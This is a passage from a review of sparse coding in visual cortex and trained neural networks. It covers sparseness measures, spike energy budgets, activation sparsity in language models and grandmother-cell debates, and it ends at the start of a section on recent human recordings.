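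Since two different objectives lead to similar filters, we can't tell from the shapes of simple cells' receptive fields which objective the brain optimizes, if either. The match is also imperfect for ICA. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites work by the neuroscientist Dario Ringach that found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of macaque simple cells.

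### The assumption of sparse, independent causes

Sparse coding also has a probabilistic interpretation. Minimising E is equivalent to finding the most probable coefficients for an image, assuming that the pixels contain Gaussian noise and that the coefficients are independent with sparse distributions. The penalty determines the shape of these distributions. With the penalty |a|, for example, the probability of a coefficient falls exponentially with its size. The independence assumption corresponds to summing a separate penalty for each coefficient.

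Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure. Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, fitted sparse coding models to images and recordings of speech. The distributions of the image features were all similar and close to the one that the penalty |a| implies, while those of the speech features varied widely. Using the same penalty for every coefficient therefore suits images better than speech.

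The assumption that the causes of images are independent is harder to defend. Contours usually continue, so an edge in one place makes a neighboring edge at a similar angle more likely. Objects also hide what is behind them, whereas dictionary vectors are added together. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that a fully independent solution may not exist. The algorithm can still learn useful features, but its success does not show that the causes are independent.

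### Two kinds of sparseness

Testing these ideas in the brain requires a measure of sparseness. Most of the experiments below use the following formula, which Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, adapted from an earlier one:

S = [1 − (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, r₁ to rₙ are one neuron's responses to n images. For population sparseness, they are the responses of n neurons to one image. In both cases, S is 0 if all the responses are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. When n is large, S is about 0.9 if a tenth of the responses are equal and the rest are zero.

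Neither kind of sparseness implies the other. The table shows four possible codes with ten neurons and ten images.

| Code | Lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron responds to a different image | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron responds equally to every image, and the rest are silent | 0 | 1 |
| All neurons respond equally to the same image and to no other | 1 | 0 |
| All neurons respond equally to every image | 0 | 0 |

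(The formula gives no value for a neuron that never responds or an image that evokes no response, so the table leaves these out.)

The two measures have the same average value if neurons are statistically independent, but real neurons are not. Researchers can measure lifetime sparseness by recording one neuron at a time, but this doesn't establish that few neurons are active at once, as an efficient code requires. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* warns that lifetime sparseness is a poor guide to how a population encodes images.

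### Larger images make V1 responses sparser

Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the animals films that imitated what would fall on a neuron's receptive field as the eyes moved over a natural scene. The films covered either just the receptive field or an area up to four times as wide. Light in the surrounding area alone does not make the neuron fire, but it can change the neuron's response to what is inside the receptive field.

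| Width of film, relative to receptive field | Average lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

The surroundings mostly suppressed responses but sometimes strengthened them. Larger films also made different neurons' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a film as a vector and measured the angle between two neurons' vectors, which is zero when the responses are proportional. The average angle rose from 51 to 67 degrees.

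Both results fit a model in which neurons compete to represent the image. But Vinje and Gallant recorded the neurons in separate sessions, so they could only estimate population sparseness. They also found no significant difference in sparseness between natural films and random sequences of gratings, so the effect does not seem to depend on natural images.

Later researchers recorded large populations of V1 neurons at once in awake macaques. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a given natural image at more than half their maximum. Such a strict threshold can make a code look very sparse. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports a more moderate average lifetime sparseness of 0.49 and 0.41 in the two monkeys. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically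 Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that there is no agreed level at which a code counts as sparse.

### Does the cortex try to be sparse?

High sparseness could be just a side effect of selective neurons, so Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, looked at how sparseness changes with visual experience. They expected that if the brain optimises sparseness, its activity would become sparser as it learns. Activity in a sparse coding model did become sparser as they trained it on natural images.

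In ferrets, by contrast, lifetime and population sparseness in V1 both fell with age (rank correlations of −0.65 and −0.75), and the neurons became more dependent on one another. Berkes and colleagues found this by recording V1 activity in 15 ferrets, aged from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched a film.

A second experiment tested whether the brain actively selects sparse descriptions. Berkes and colleagues give the example of a signal y = x₁ + 1.3x₂. If y is 2, the sparse descriptions are x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, or x₁ = 0 with x₂ ≈ 1.54. The units have to inhibit each other to select one of them. When they weakened the connections between units in their model, several units responded to the same input and sparseness fell.

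Anaesthesia should have a similar effect in the brain, since it disrupts connections within the cortex more than the signals arriving from the eyes. But in three rats, V1 activity was sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake.

Anaesthesia also reduces background firing, which can raise S even if a neuron is no more selective. A neuron that fires ten spikes for one image in ten and none for the others has a lifetime sparseness of 1. If it fires one extra spike for every image, its lifetime sparseness drops to 0.77. Reduced background firing is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Berkes and colleagues also counted the neurons active above a threshold. Constant shifts in firing do not affect this count, and it also indicated sparser activity under anaesthesia.

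In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied to the ferret result by showing that a sparse coding model can become less sparse as it learns. They ran Olshausen and Field's program twice, changing only the size of the random numbers in the starting dictionary. Sparseness rose during training when these numbers were large and fell when they were small.

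This happens because short dictionary vectors need large coefficients to reproduce an image. The penalty discourages large coefficients, so few units stay active. As the vectors grow during training, more units can become active. Zylberberg and DeWeese found the same two patterns in a more biologically realistic model with spiking neurons. The model's final receptive fields matched those of macaques equally well in both cases.

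This reply removes the contradiction, but it means that changes in sparseness during development are weak evidence for or against sparse coding. The reply does not explain the anaesthesia result, which Zylberberg and DeWeese accept may be a further challenge for sparse coding. They also acknowledge that the growing dependence between ferret neurons conflicts with redundancy reduction.

*Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that adult V1 responses became sparser and less correlated after several days of exposure to a set of images. Neurons with low or moderate activity responded less, while highly active ones barely changed. This shows that experience can make cortical responses sparser, but not that the cortex optimises sparseness.

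However, many V1 neurons are not especially selective. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained artificial networks to predict the responses of individual macaque neurons, then used the networks to estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. They analysed 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area. Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images, but many fired steadily even when the screen was blank, and certain features raised their activity while different ones lowered it.

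The estimates depend on the networks' accuracy, though they agreed moderately well with recorded responses to a smaller set of images. Karantzas and colleagues point out that a population can be sparse even if its individual neurons are broadly tuned, because different neurons can be active for different images. Broad tuning is also partly compatible with Olshausen and Field's model, whose coefficients can be positive or negative. But a negative coefficient in that model represents the same patch with light and dark reversed, whereas the features that suppressed these neurons often seemed unrelated to the ones that excited them.

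## How many units are active at once in trained networks

Spikes use a lot of energy, so the brain benefits from keeping most neurons quiet, whatever the structure of natural images. An artificial network on ordinary hardware usually saves no energy when a unit outputs zero. Yet in some trained networks, only a few per cent of the units in a layer are active for any one input.

### The energy cost of spikes

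After a spike, a neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane, and so do the neurons that receive the signal. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated that spikes account for 47% of the energy that signalling uses in a rat's grey matter, their effects on receiving neurons for 34%, and maintaining the neurons' resting voltage for 13%. From this budget, they predicted that at most 15% of neurons would be active at once.

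In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated a stricter limit for the human cortex. Each spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, of which 2.2 billion go into pumping ions. After the cortex meets its other energy needs, about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain for this pumping. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If active neurons fire 50 times a second and the rest are silent, only 1 neuron in 312 can be active at once.

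When Lennie chose fairly extreme values that all reduced the energy each spike used or increased the energy available, the estimated average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about 1 active neuron in 53. The limit applies to the cortex as a whole, and blood flow can direct energy to the regions that need it. For strongly stimulated visual cortex, Lennie estimated that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons are active.

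These figures show how much activity the brain can afford, but a short calculation also gives the most economical level. Suppose that a silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy and an active one uses r, and that each neuron is active with probability p, independently of the others. The information per unit of energy is then:

H(p) / [1 + (r − 1)p], where H(p) is the entropy of a neuron that is on with probability p

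If an active neuron uses no more energy than an inactive one (r = 1), information per unit of energy is highest when half the neurons are active. Lennie estimated that firing at 50 spikes per second uses more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting voltage. With r = 100, the best p is about 3%, and the code carries about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy as with half the neurons active. Lennie reports the same optimum, citing an analysis by Levy and Baxter.

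### The cost of a zero in an artificial network

An ordinary artificial network is close to the case r = 1. A graphics processor takes as long to multiply a weight by zero as by any other number, unless the software skips the calculation. The energy argument therefore gives no reason for fewer than half the units to be active.

Models of the brain often penalize activity, unlike ordinary network training. In *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, for example, Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues (2025) give each population of neurons a loss equal to its encoding error plus β times a metabolic cost that rises with firing rates. A neuron in their model fires only if the spike will reduce this loss. The sparse coding cost function has the same form, with λ in place of β.

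Skipping zeros is also difficult, because their positions change with every input and processors work most efficiently on regular blocks of numbers. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes specialised software that made a sparse model with 2 billion weights 20.5% faster, a much smaller speedup than the proportion of zeros would suggest.

### Counting active units

Most language models are transformers, in which feed-forward layers alternate with attention layers that combine information from different tokens. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active units in the feed-forward layers of T5-Base, an early language model. Each of these layers has 3,072 ReLU units. Before training, the weights are random, so about half the units are active and the rest receive negative sums and output zero. After training, an average of 2.7%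 were active, or about 83 units per layer. Averages for individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12%.

Li and colleagues recorded the first layer's responses to about 410,000 tokens and found that every unit was active at least occasionally, while 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. This rules out the possibility that the low figure came from a small, densely active group of units while the rest were dead, meaning that they never responded to anything. The layer was therefore sparse in both the population and the lifetime sense. Wider layers had a smaller percentage of active units but a larger number of them.

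Some newer models use squared ReLU, which also outputs exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros in a small language model rose quickly from 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion weights, the share was 93%.

Most current language models, however, use a different design. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common choice is SwiGLU, in which a unit's activation is the product of two numbers:

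activation = u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Both u and g are weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and g acts as a gate. SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is very negative, but not exactly zero. It is −0.27 at g = −1 and −0.03 at g = −5. If any nonzero output counts as active, nearly every unit is active for every token.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore tested how many activations a model can do without. For each token, they kept the largest activations, set the rest to zero and measured the model's accuracy on nine sets of questions. They found the largest share of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy. The table gives the share that remained, alongside the exact counts for ReLU models.

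| Model | Activation function | Units counted | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | nonzero | 2.7% |
| ViT-B/16, an image classifier | ReLU | nonzero | 6.3% |
| Small language model, 162 million weights | squared ReLU | nonzero | 18% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion weights | squared ReLU | nonzero | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | gated | needed for 99% of accuracy | 48% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | gated | needed for 99% of accuracy | 50% |
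| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | gated | needed for 99% of accuracy | 26% |

Larger models generally needed a smaller share. Fine-tuning to follow instructions reduced it further in the larger models, to 38% in Llama 3.1 and 16% in the largest Gemma. The share also varied considerably between sets of questions.

The two kinds of figure are not comparable, and a model that needs only half its units is not necessarily sparse. A long list of independent Gaussian values is not a sparse code, yet the half closest to zero contributes only 7% of the sum of squares, so removing it should often do little harm. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models also tolerate zeroing many of the inputs to their feed-forward layers, although these inputs don't come directly from an activation function. In the largest Gemma, they could remove 51% of these inputs, compared with 53% of the gate values. The 26%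 and 16% figures are better evidence of sparseness, because the three-quarters of a Gaussian list closest to zero would contain more than a quarter of the sum of squares.

Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their feed-forward units uncomputed. Each of their feed-forward layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model runs only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 out of 128, so it computes only 6% of the layer's units. Setting activations within an expert to zero does about as little harm as it does in ordinary models, or less. If half of them could be zeroed without harm, only about 3% of the layer's units would matter for a given token. Skipping a whole expert does save computation, so these models have something like the brain's energy budget, but their designers set the number of active experts before training.

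### Sparseness without structured data

Sparse coding attributes sparse activity to the structure of natural images, each of which contains only a few edges or objects. Li and colleagues tested whether sparse activity in trained transformers depends on such structure. They trained image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active after training. In a third experiment, the network saw a new random image with a random label every time, so it could not succeed by memorising them. Between 10% and 20% of units in the middle layers were active, more than in the first two experiments but still far below the 50% active before training.

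These experiments show that the data affect how sparse a network becomes, but that natural structure isn't necessary. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in gradient descent itself. Suppose that a layer's activations aⱼ determine the network's output through random weight vectors vⱼ:

f = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with loss ½|f − y|², where y is the correct output

If unit i is active, the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's input is:

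vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

The random weights average zero and are uncorrelated with one another and with y, so every term except aᵢ|vᵢ|² averages to zero. That term is positive, so gradient descent tends to reduce the input to every active unit. An active unit in an untrained network adds a random vector to the output, and removing it reduces the expected error. Once a ReLU unit's input for an example falls below zero, its slope is zero, so that example no longer changes the unit's weights.

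The argument holds only at the start of training, because the outgoing weights soon depend on the correct outputs. Consistent with this, the share of active units falls early in training and then stays fairly stable. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) extends the proof from the end of the network to any intermediate layer and attributes sparse activity to a resulting drift of the weights towards negative values. The strength of this drift depends on the activation function, the loss and how the network rescales activations between layers.

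*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) offers an explanation of sparse activity that also covers later training. A flat minimum is a solution whose error barely changes when the weights change slightly, and the randomness of ordinary training is thought to favour such solutions. Sparse activity makes a solution flatter because when a unit is inactive for a given input, small changes to its outgoing weights don't affect the output. As evidence, the paper cites earlier work in which training methods designed to find flat minima produced sparser activity.

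### Noise added during training

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, propose that noise in the training inputs can cause sparse activity, and that this could apply to brains as well. They trained a network with one layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct small colour photographs, or a compressed description of them, after adding Gaussian noise to the input. Although they did not penalise activity, fewer units were active for each input as they added more noise, up to a point.

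This is because of the shape of ReLU. The table shows how much noise gets through to a unit's output when the noise reaching the unit has a standard deviation of 1.

| Input without noise | State without noise | Mean squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | off | 0.006 |
| 0 | at the threshold | 0.5 |
| 2 | on | 0.96 |

A unit whose input is well below its threshold blocks nearly all the noise, so the input should stay there unless the unit carries useful information. When the unit is active, its input should be well above the threshold so that noise can't switch it off. Larger weights alone can't achieve this, because they amplify the noise equally. The unit has to respond to a pattern that stands out from the noise and differs from the patterns other units respond to, because similar units pass on similar errors.

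The units behaved as this reasoning predicts. They became inactive by default, and many of those trained on noisy photographs developed receptive fields that resembled the edge detectors of V1 or the centre-surround cells of the retina. The linear filters in Atick's theory of the retina suppress noise by averaging, but ReLU units can also suppress it by outputting zero.

The effect extended to small language models. Bricken and colleagues added noise before each of three feed-forward layers, then removed it partway through training. In the three layers, 6%, 2% and 13% of units were active, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in a model trained without noise, and the two models performed about equally well. But in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the sparseness came from dead units, and accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62% even after the noise was removed.

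Bricken and colleagues conclude that noise may be the main reason for sparse coding in the brain, with energy savings as an added benefit. Their experiments show that noise can produce sparse activity without a penalty on energy use, but not which of the two came first in evolution. Noise is a poor explanation for networks such as T5, which became very sparse without added input noise. Noise also didn't always produce sparsity, since one noisy network trained with plain gradient descent, small steps and large batches kept about half its units active.

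### Activation functions and weight decay

Bricken and colleagues also found that noise does not make units sparse if they use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. Such a unit can block noise by being either fully on or fully off. The flat minima paper likewise reports that tanh, another S-shaped function, hinders sparse activity.

*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a language model trained with SiLU had no activations of exactly zero, but switching it to ReLU for the last part of training made about 80% of them zero. The switch alone made the model uncompetitive. Choosing randomly between the two functions earlier in training fixed this, and the resulting model still had many zeros when run with ReLU. The paper also reports that many units had incoming weights close to zero and were effectively dead, so the percentage of zeros can overstate how sparse activity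 is among the useful units.

The activation function also affects how a layer divides a task among its units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, worked this out for very wide networks that learn to classify inputs. Training included weight decay (the penalty on squared weights), which they made stronger for larger training sets. They defined a unit's code as the set of classes that activate it, and found three outcomes for the same kind of task:

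- With linear units, every unit responds to every class, with varying strength.
- With sigmoidal units, there are only a few different codes, and many units share each one.
- With ReLU, a few units carry the information about the classes. In an example with 500 units and three classes, three units each responded strongly to one class, while the others were largely indifferent to class.

Weight decay helps explain the difference between sigmoidal and ReLU units. Suppose the output is the average of 500 units' contributions and has to reach 1. A sigmoidal unit's activation can't exceed 1, so a single unit would need an outgoing weight of 500, with a penalty of 250,000. If all 500 units contribute equally, each needs a weight of only about 1, and the penalties sum to about 500. A ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit, so a single unit can produce the same output with an activation of about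 22 and an outgoing weight of about 22. The penalty is then no larger than if all the units contributed equally. Weight decay therefore allows a ReLU network to rely on a few units, and the full theory shows that this is the typical solution.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the ReLU solution a sparse code because few units carry information about the classes. The remaining units can still be active, so the theory does not explain why only 2.7% of T5's units respond to a token. The researchers checked their predictions on random data and small image sets, including handwritten digits. They found the same kinds of code when they trained without noise, and concluded that weight decay tied to dataset size seems to be crucial. Tying weight decay to dataset size is not common practice, which may explain why other researchers had not seen such clear codes.

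### Sparseness by design

Designers can impose sparse activity. Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations in each feed-forward layer of an image classifier and set the other 2,944 to zero, during and after training. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 75%. On photographs with added Gaussian noise, it rose from 39.5% to 42.3%, as expected if inactive units block noise. *Spark Transformer* (2025) applies a similar limit to a version of the language model Gemma 2, in which 1,106 of 13,824 units are active for each token.

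Activity can also be penalised, as in sparse coding. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* added a mild penalty on the absolute values of the activations. This cut the average number of nonzero activations by orders of magnitude, with no loss of performance beyond random variation. Ordinary training had evidently left many more units active than the models needed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks tend toward the sparsest adequate code by themselves.

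Some researchers want codes that are both sparse and binary, partly because they hope to use less energy. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) compares ways to represent images of handwritten digits with 1,024 units, exactly 16 of which are on. A code with one active unit in each of 16 groups of 64 can carry up to 96 bits, or 6 bits per active unit. A dense binary code with 1,024 independent units carries more information in total, but only 2 bits per active unit.

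A fixed number of active units doesn't guarantee a good code, since the same 16 units could be on for every image. Ramos and colleagues therefore measured how evenly each method used its units and how well the codes preserved similarities between digits. These goals often conflicted. An autoencoder trained by gradient descent separated the digits best when it used its units unevenly. Sparse coding in the style of Olshausen and Field preserved similarities worst, probably because the researchers had to convert its graded coefficients to ones and zeros. Only one method used its units almost evenly while preserving a reasonable amount of similarity. It has local learning rules, and the units in each group compete to respond to a patch of the image. The comparison used only 1,000 images and did not measure how much energy each method consumes.

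### Sparse units and sparse features

The sparse activity of ordinary ReLU networks looks mainly like a by-product of how people build and train them. It appears without a penalty on activity and even without structured data, and it depends heavily on the activation function. Efficient coding better explains sparse activity in networks whose designers limit or penalise activity, because those networks have a constraint like the brain's. The noise experiments fall between these two cases, because sparse activity helped the network preserve information about its input even though training did not reward sparsity.

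The number of active units doesn't determine whether a network's features are sparse. Suppose that a layer represents 100 independent features, each present in 5% of inputs, and that every feature contributes to every unit's input. The features are sparse, since only five are present at a time on average. But the chance that none is present is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so at least one feature affects every unit 99.4% of the time, and the units' inputs are almost never zero.

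A sparse unit can also respond to several features. If three unrelated features each occur in 1% of inputs and all activate the same unit, the unit is active about 3% of the time, but its activity alone doesn't show which feature is present. Bricken (2025) covers sparse units and sparse features in separate chapters of *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, one on noise that makes units sparse and the other on sparse autoencoders, which search for sparse features in a network whose units respond to mixtures of them.

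## Grandmother cells and highly selective units

A unit that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things. A grandmother cell would respond to only one person or thing, regardless of how that person or thing appears. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether such cells exist. The question is hard to settle in people because researchers cannot show a patient everything the patient knows, but they can test the units of an artificial network far more thoroughly.

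### Grandmother cells and cardinal cells

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. A fictional Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, erases the concept of "mother" from a patient's mind by removing the several thousand neurons that represent her. He then turns to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed the idea seriously in 1967. Some V1 neurons respond to lines, and Konorski reasoned that later stages might combine such responses until single "gnostic" neurons represented whole faces or objects.

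Lettvin and Konorski both thought that many neurons could represent the same thing, but that each of those neurons would represent only that thing.

In 1961 Barlow speculated that perhaps only one neuron is active at the highest level. He took a more moderate position in 1972, arguing that perception rests on a small number of highly selective neurons and that the aim of processing in higher sensory centres is to represent the input "by activity in as few neurons as possible". The psychologist William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. Barlow called his neurons cardinal cells, because the Church has many cardinals but only one pope.

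Several cardinal cells are active at once, and what someone perceives depends on the combination, so a single cell need not represent a whole person. One cell might respond to elderly faces, another to a certain kind of smile and another to a particular voice, and each would also be active when other people are present. Cardinal cells therefore form a sparse distributed code, unlike grandmother cells, which form a local code. Losing one cardinal cell would slightly impair the perception of many people, whereas Lettvin's surgeon removes a patient's entire concept of one person.

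### How many things each code can represent

The usual argument against local codes is that they waste capacity. With one unit for each thing, 100 units can represent 100 things. If each thing instead has its own pattern of five active units, the number of available patterns is:

100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

A code with 5 of 100 units active at a time is still sparse, but it has about 75 million possible patterns, so each pattern can convey 26 bits. A code with only one of the 100 units active can convey 6.6 bits.

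Distributed codes can become ambiguous when several things are present at once. Suppose two five-unit patterns with no units in common are active together. There are 126 ways to divide the ten active units into two groups of five, so the activity alone doesn't show which two things are present. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues discuss this problem as the "superposition catastrophe". A local code avoids it, because two active units mean that two things are present.

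The problem is much smaller if the code uses only a few of the possible patterns. A code with 1,000 randomly chosen patterns still represents ten times as many things as a local code. When two of its patterns are active, the chance that any of the other 998 lies entirely within the same ten units is only about 0.3%, so a later stage that knows which patterns are in use can almost always identify the pair. But with five patterns and 25 active units, an average of 0.7 other patterns would falsely appear to be present. A sparse distributed code can therefore reduce confusion by giving up capacity, while a local code eliminates confusion.

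Local codes also make fast learning easier. A network can store something new by assigning an unused unit to it and changing only that unit's weights. In a distributed code, the new pattern shares units with old ones, so learning it may damage what the network has already stored. Barlow's 2001 argument about counting favours local codes for a similar reason.

### What memories cost in synapses

The capacity argument is based on the number of patterns that neurons can form. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argue that a memory system is limited instead by the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) available for storage. They agree that the input to such a system needs a distributed code, because it must be able to represent faces the person has never seen, but the memory system itself only has to recognise the faces it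 has stored.

Collins and Jin estimate that a synapse stores roughly one bit and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If the brain stores R memories of A bits each, the number of neurons it needs is about:

RA / 10,000

Suppose someone remembers 5,000 people, with 10,000 bits of information about each. Storing this takes 50 million synapses, which belong to about 5,000 neurons. Even a distributed code would therefore need about one neuron per person, so using a grandmother cell for each person would require few or no extra neurons. If the memories contained much less information, a distributed code could use fewer neurons.

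To illustrate the argument, Collins and Jin compare two models that store descriptions of people. Each description has 50 properties, each with 20 possible values. A distributed model by John Hopfield stores these descriptions in about a million synapses between 1,000 neurons, and its recall gets noticeably worse at around 250 people. A model by Baum, Moody and Wilczek adds one memory neuron for each person. With 500 memory neurons, it has about the same number of synapses as Hopfield's model but can store twice as many descriptions.

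The local model can also recall a person from partial information. Each memory neuron receives connections from the 50 input neurons that are active for its person. An unrelated person activates only two or three of these by chance, while a quarter of the right person's properties activates 12 or 13. If its threshold is between these numbers, the memory neuron responds to the partial description and then activates the neurons for the person's remaining properties.

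This argument weakens an objection to grandmother cells, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses them. It also depends on how much information a typical memory contains, and Collins and Jin give an illustrative figure for this, not a measurement.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known evidence comes from eight people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used these electrodes to record from neurons while the patients looked at pictures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

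In a first session, patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers identified the pictures that had produced a response, then showed three to eight different views of each picture's subject in a second session. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers counted activity as a response only if it was at least five standard deviations above its average level before the picture appeared.

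Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Only 132 signals responded to any picture, and those responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Of these 132 signals, 51 had an invariant response, meaning that it distinguished different views of one subject from the other pictures. The subject was an individual person for 38 of the 51 signals, and a landmark, animal or food for the rest.

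One hippocampal neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of about five spikes. It was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A shared visual feature is unlikely to explain this range of responses.

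Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different subjects, and the patients saw pictures of only a tiny fraction of what they could recognise. The researchers also thought that if each neuron responded to only one thing, they probably would not have found an effective picture so quickly. When they tested the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

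### How many things one neuron responds to

A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 could easily respond to many other things that weren't shown. Suppose a person knows 20,000 things, a neuron responds to 100 of them (0.5%), and researchers show 100 of the 20,000 at random. The neuron will respond to none of those shown 61% of the time, to exactly one 30% of the time, and to more than one 9% of the time. Among such neurons that respond at all, about three-quarters will therefore respond to only one and look like grandmother cells.

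In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated from 1,425 signals, recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients, that a neuron most likely responds to between 0.2% and 1% of stimuli. At 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

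Waydo and colleagues regard these figures as upper bounds. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and the patients saw familiar things, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones. Possibly, too, these neurons track things the person has encountered recently, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of several hundred things.

The estimate also assumes that all the neurons are equally selective. Collins and Jin object that a few broadly responsive neurons and a large number of grandmother cells could produce a similar average. In their analysis, fewer than 5% of the detected neurons each respond to about 4% of pictures, while the rest each respond to about 0.02%. After allowing for silent neurons, they calculate that the highly selective group could distinguish 100,000 or more categories.

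This analysis has a serious weakness because it assumes that each of the 51 invariant signals responded to exactly one picture in the first session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not report this. They defined invariance from responses to different views in the second session.

The figures from Waydo and colleagues provide better evidence that selectivity varies. If every neuron responded to 0.54% of stimuli, a typical session should have yielded about 16 signals that responded to a total of 18 pictures. The actual averages were about 8 signals and 16 pictures. The responses came from fewer neurons than expected, so some neurons were probably much more responsive than others. That doesn't mean the least responsive ones were grandmother cells.

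### Bowers and his critics

In a 2009 article in *Psychological Review*, Bowers argued that neuroscientists had rejected grandmother cells too readily. One of his main points was that a unit in a local code can respond to more than one thing. Some models of reading have one unit for each word, but the unit for "cat" might also respond weakly to "cap" because the words share letters. Someone recording from this unit would see it respond to several words and might wrongly conclude that the code is distributed. Bowers held that the unit still stands for "cat", the word that activates it most strongly.

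David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers understood distributed codes too narrowly, because these codes can include highly selective neurons. They saw a more basic difficulty in deciding which things a local code represents. A person can recognise a grandmother, her face and her kitchen, and can distinguish how she looks now from how she looked 20 years ago. A theory that gives each thing its own unit has to specify which of these count as separate things.

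Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, also replying in 2010, concentrated on the recordings. If only one neuron in a billion stood for Jennifer Aniston, researchers would almost certainly never have found it. Many neurons could instead stand for her alone, but this is nearly impossible to prove because some untested picture might also activate them. Some of the recorded neurons did respond to several people or things, often related ones. The hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if researchers can choose the concept after seeing the responses, for example by saying that the Aniston neuron really stands for "actresses in *Friends*".

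*The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), a history of the grandmother cell idea, objects that Bowers relies too much on showing that such cells are possible. His argument shows that a neuron's weak response to a second stimulus can't rule out a local code. But it also makes recordings less useful as evidence, because it means a local code and a sparse distributed code can produce similar responses. To distinguish the two codes, researchers would need to know how later neurons use the activity.

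### Human recordings from 2025 and 2026

Neuroscientists now usually call neurons like the Aniston neuron "concept cells", but they still disagree about whether these cells respond in an all-or-none way. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argued that coding in the medial temporal lobe is mostly invariant, and that the neocortex supplies the sensory details of a memory.

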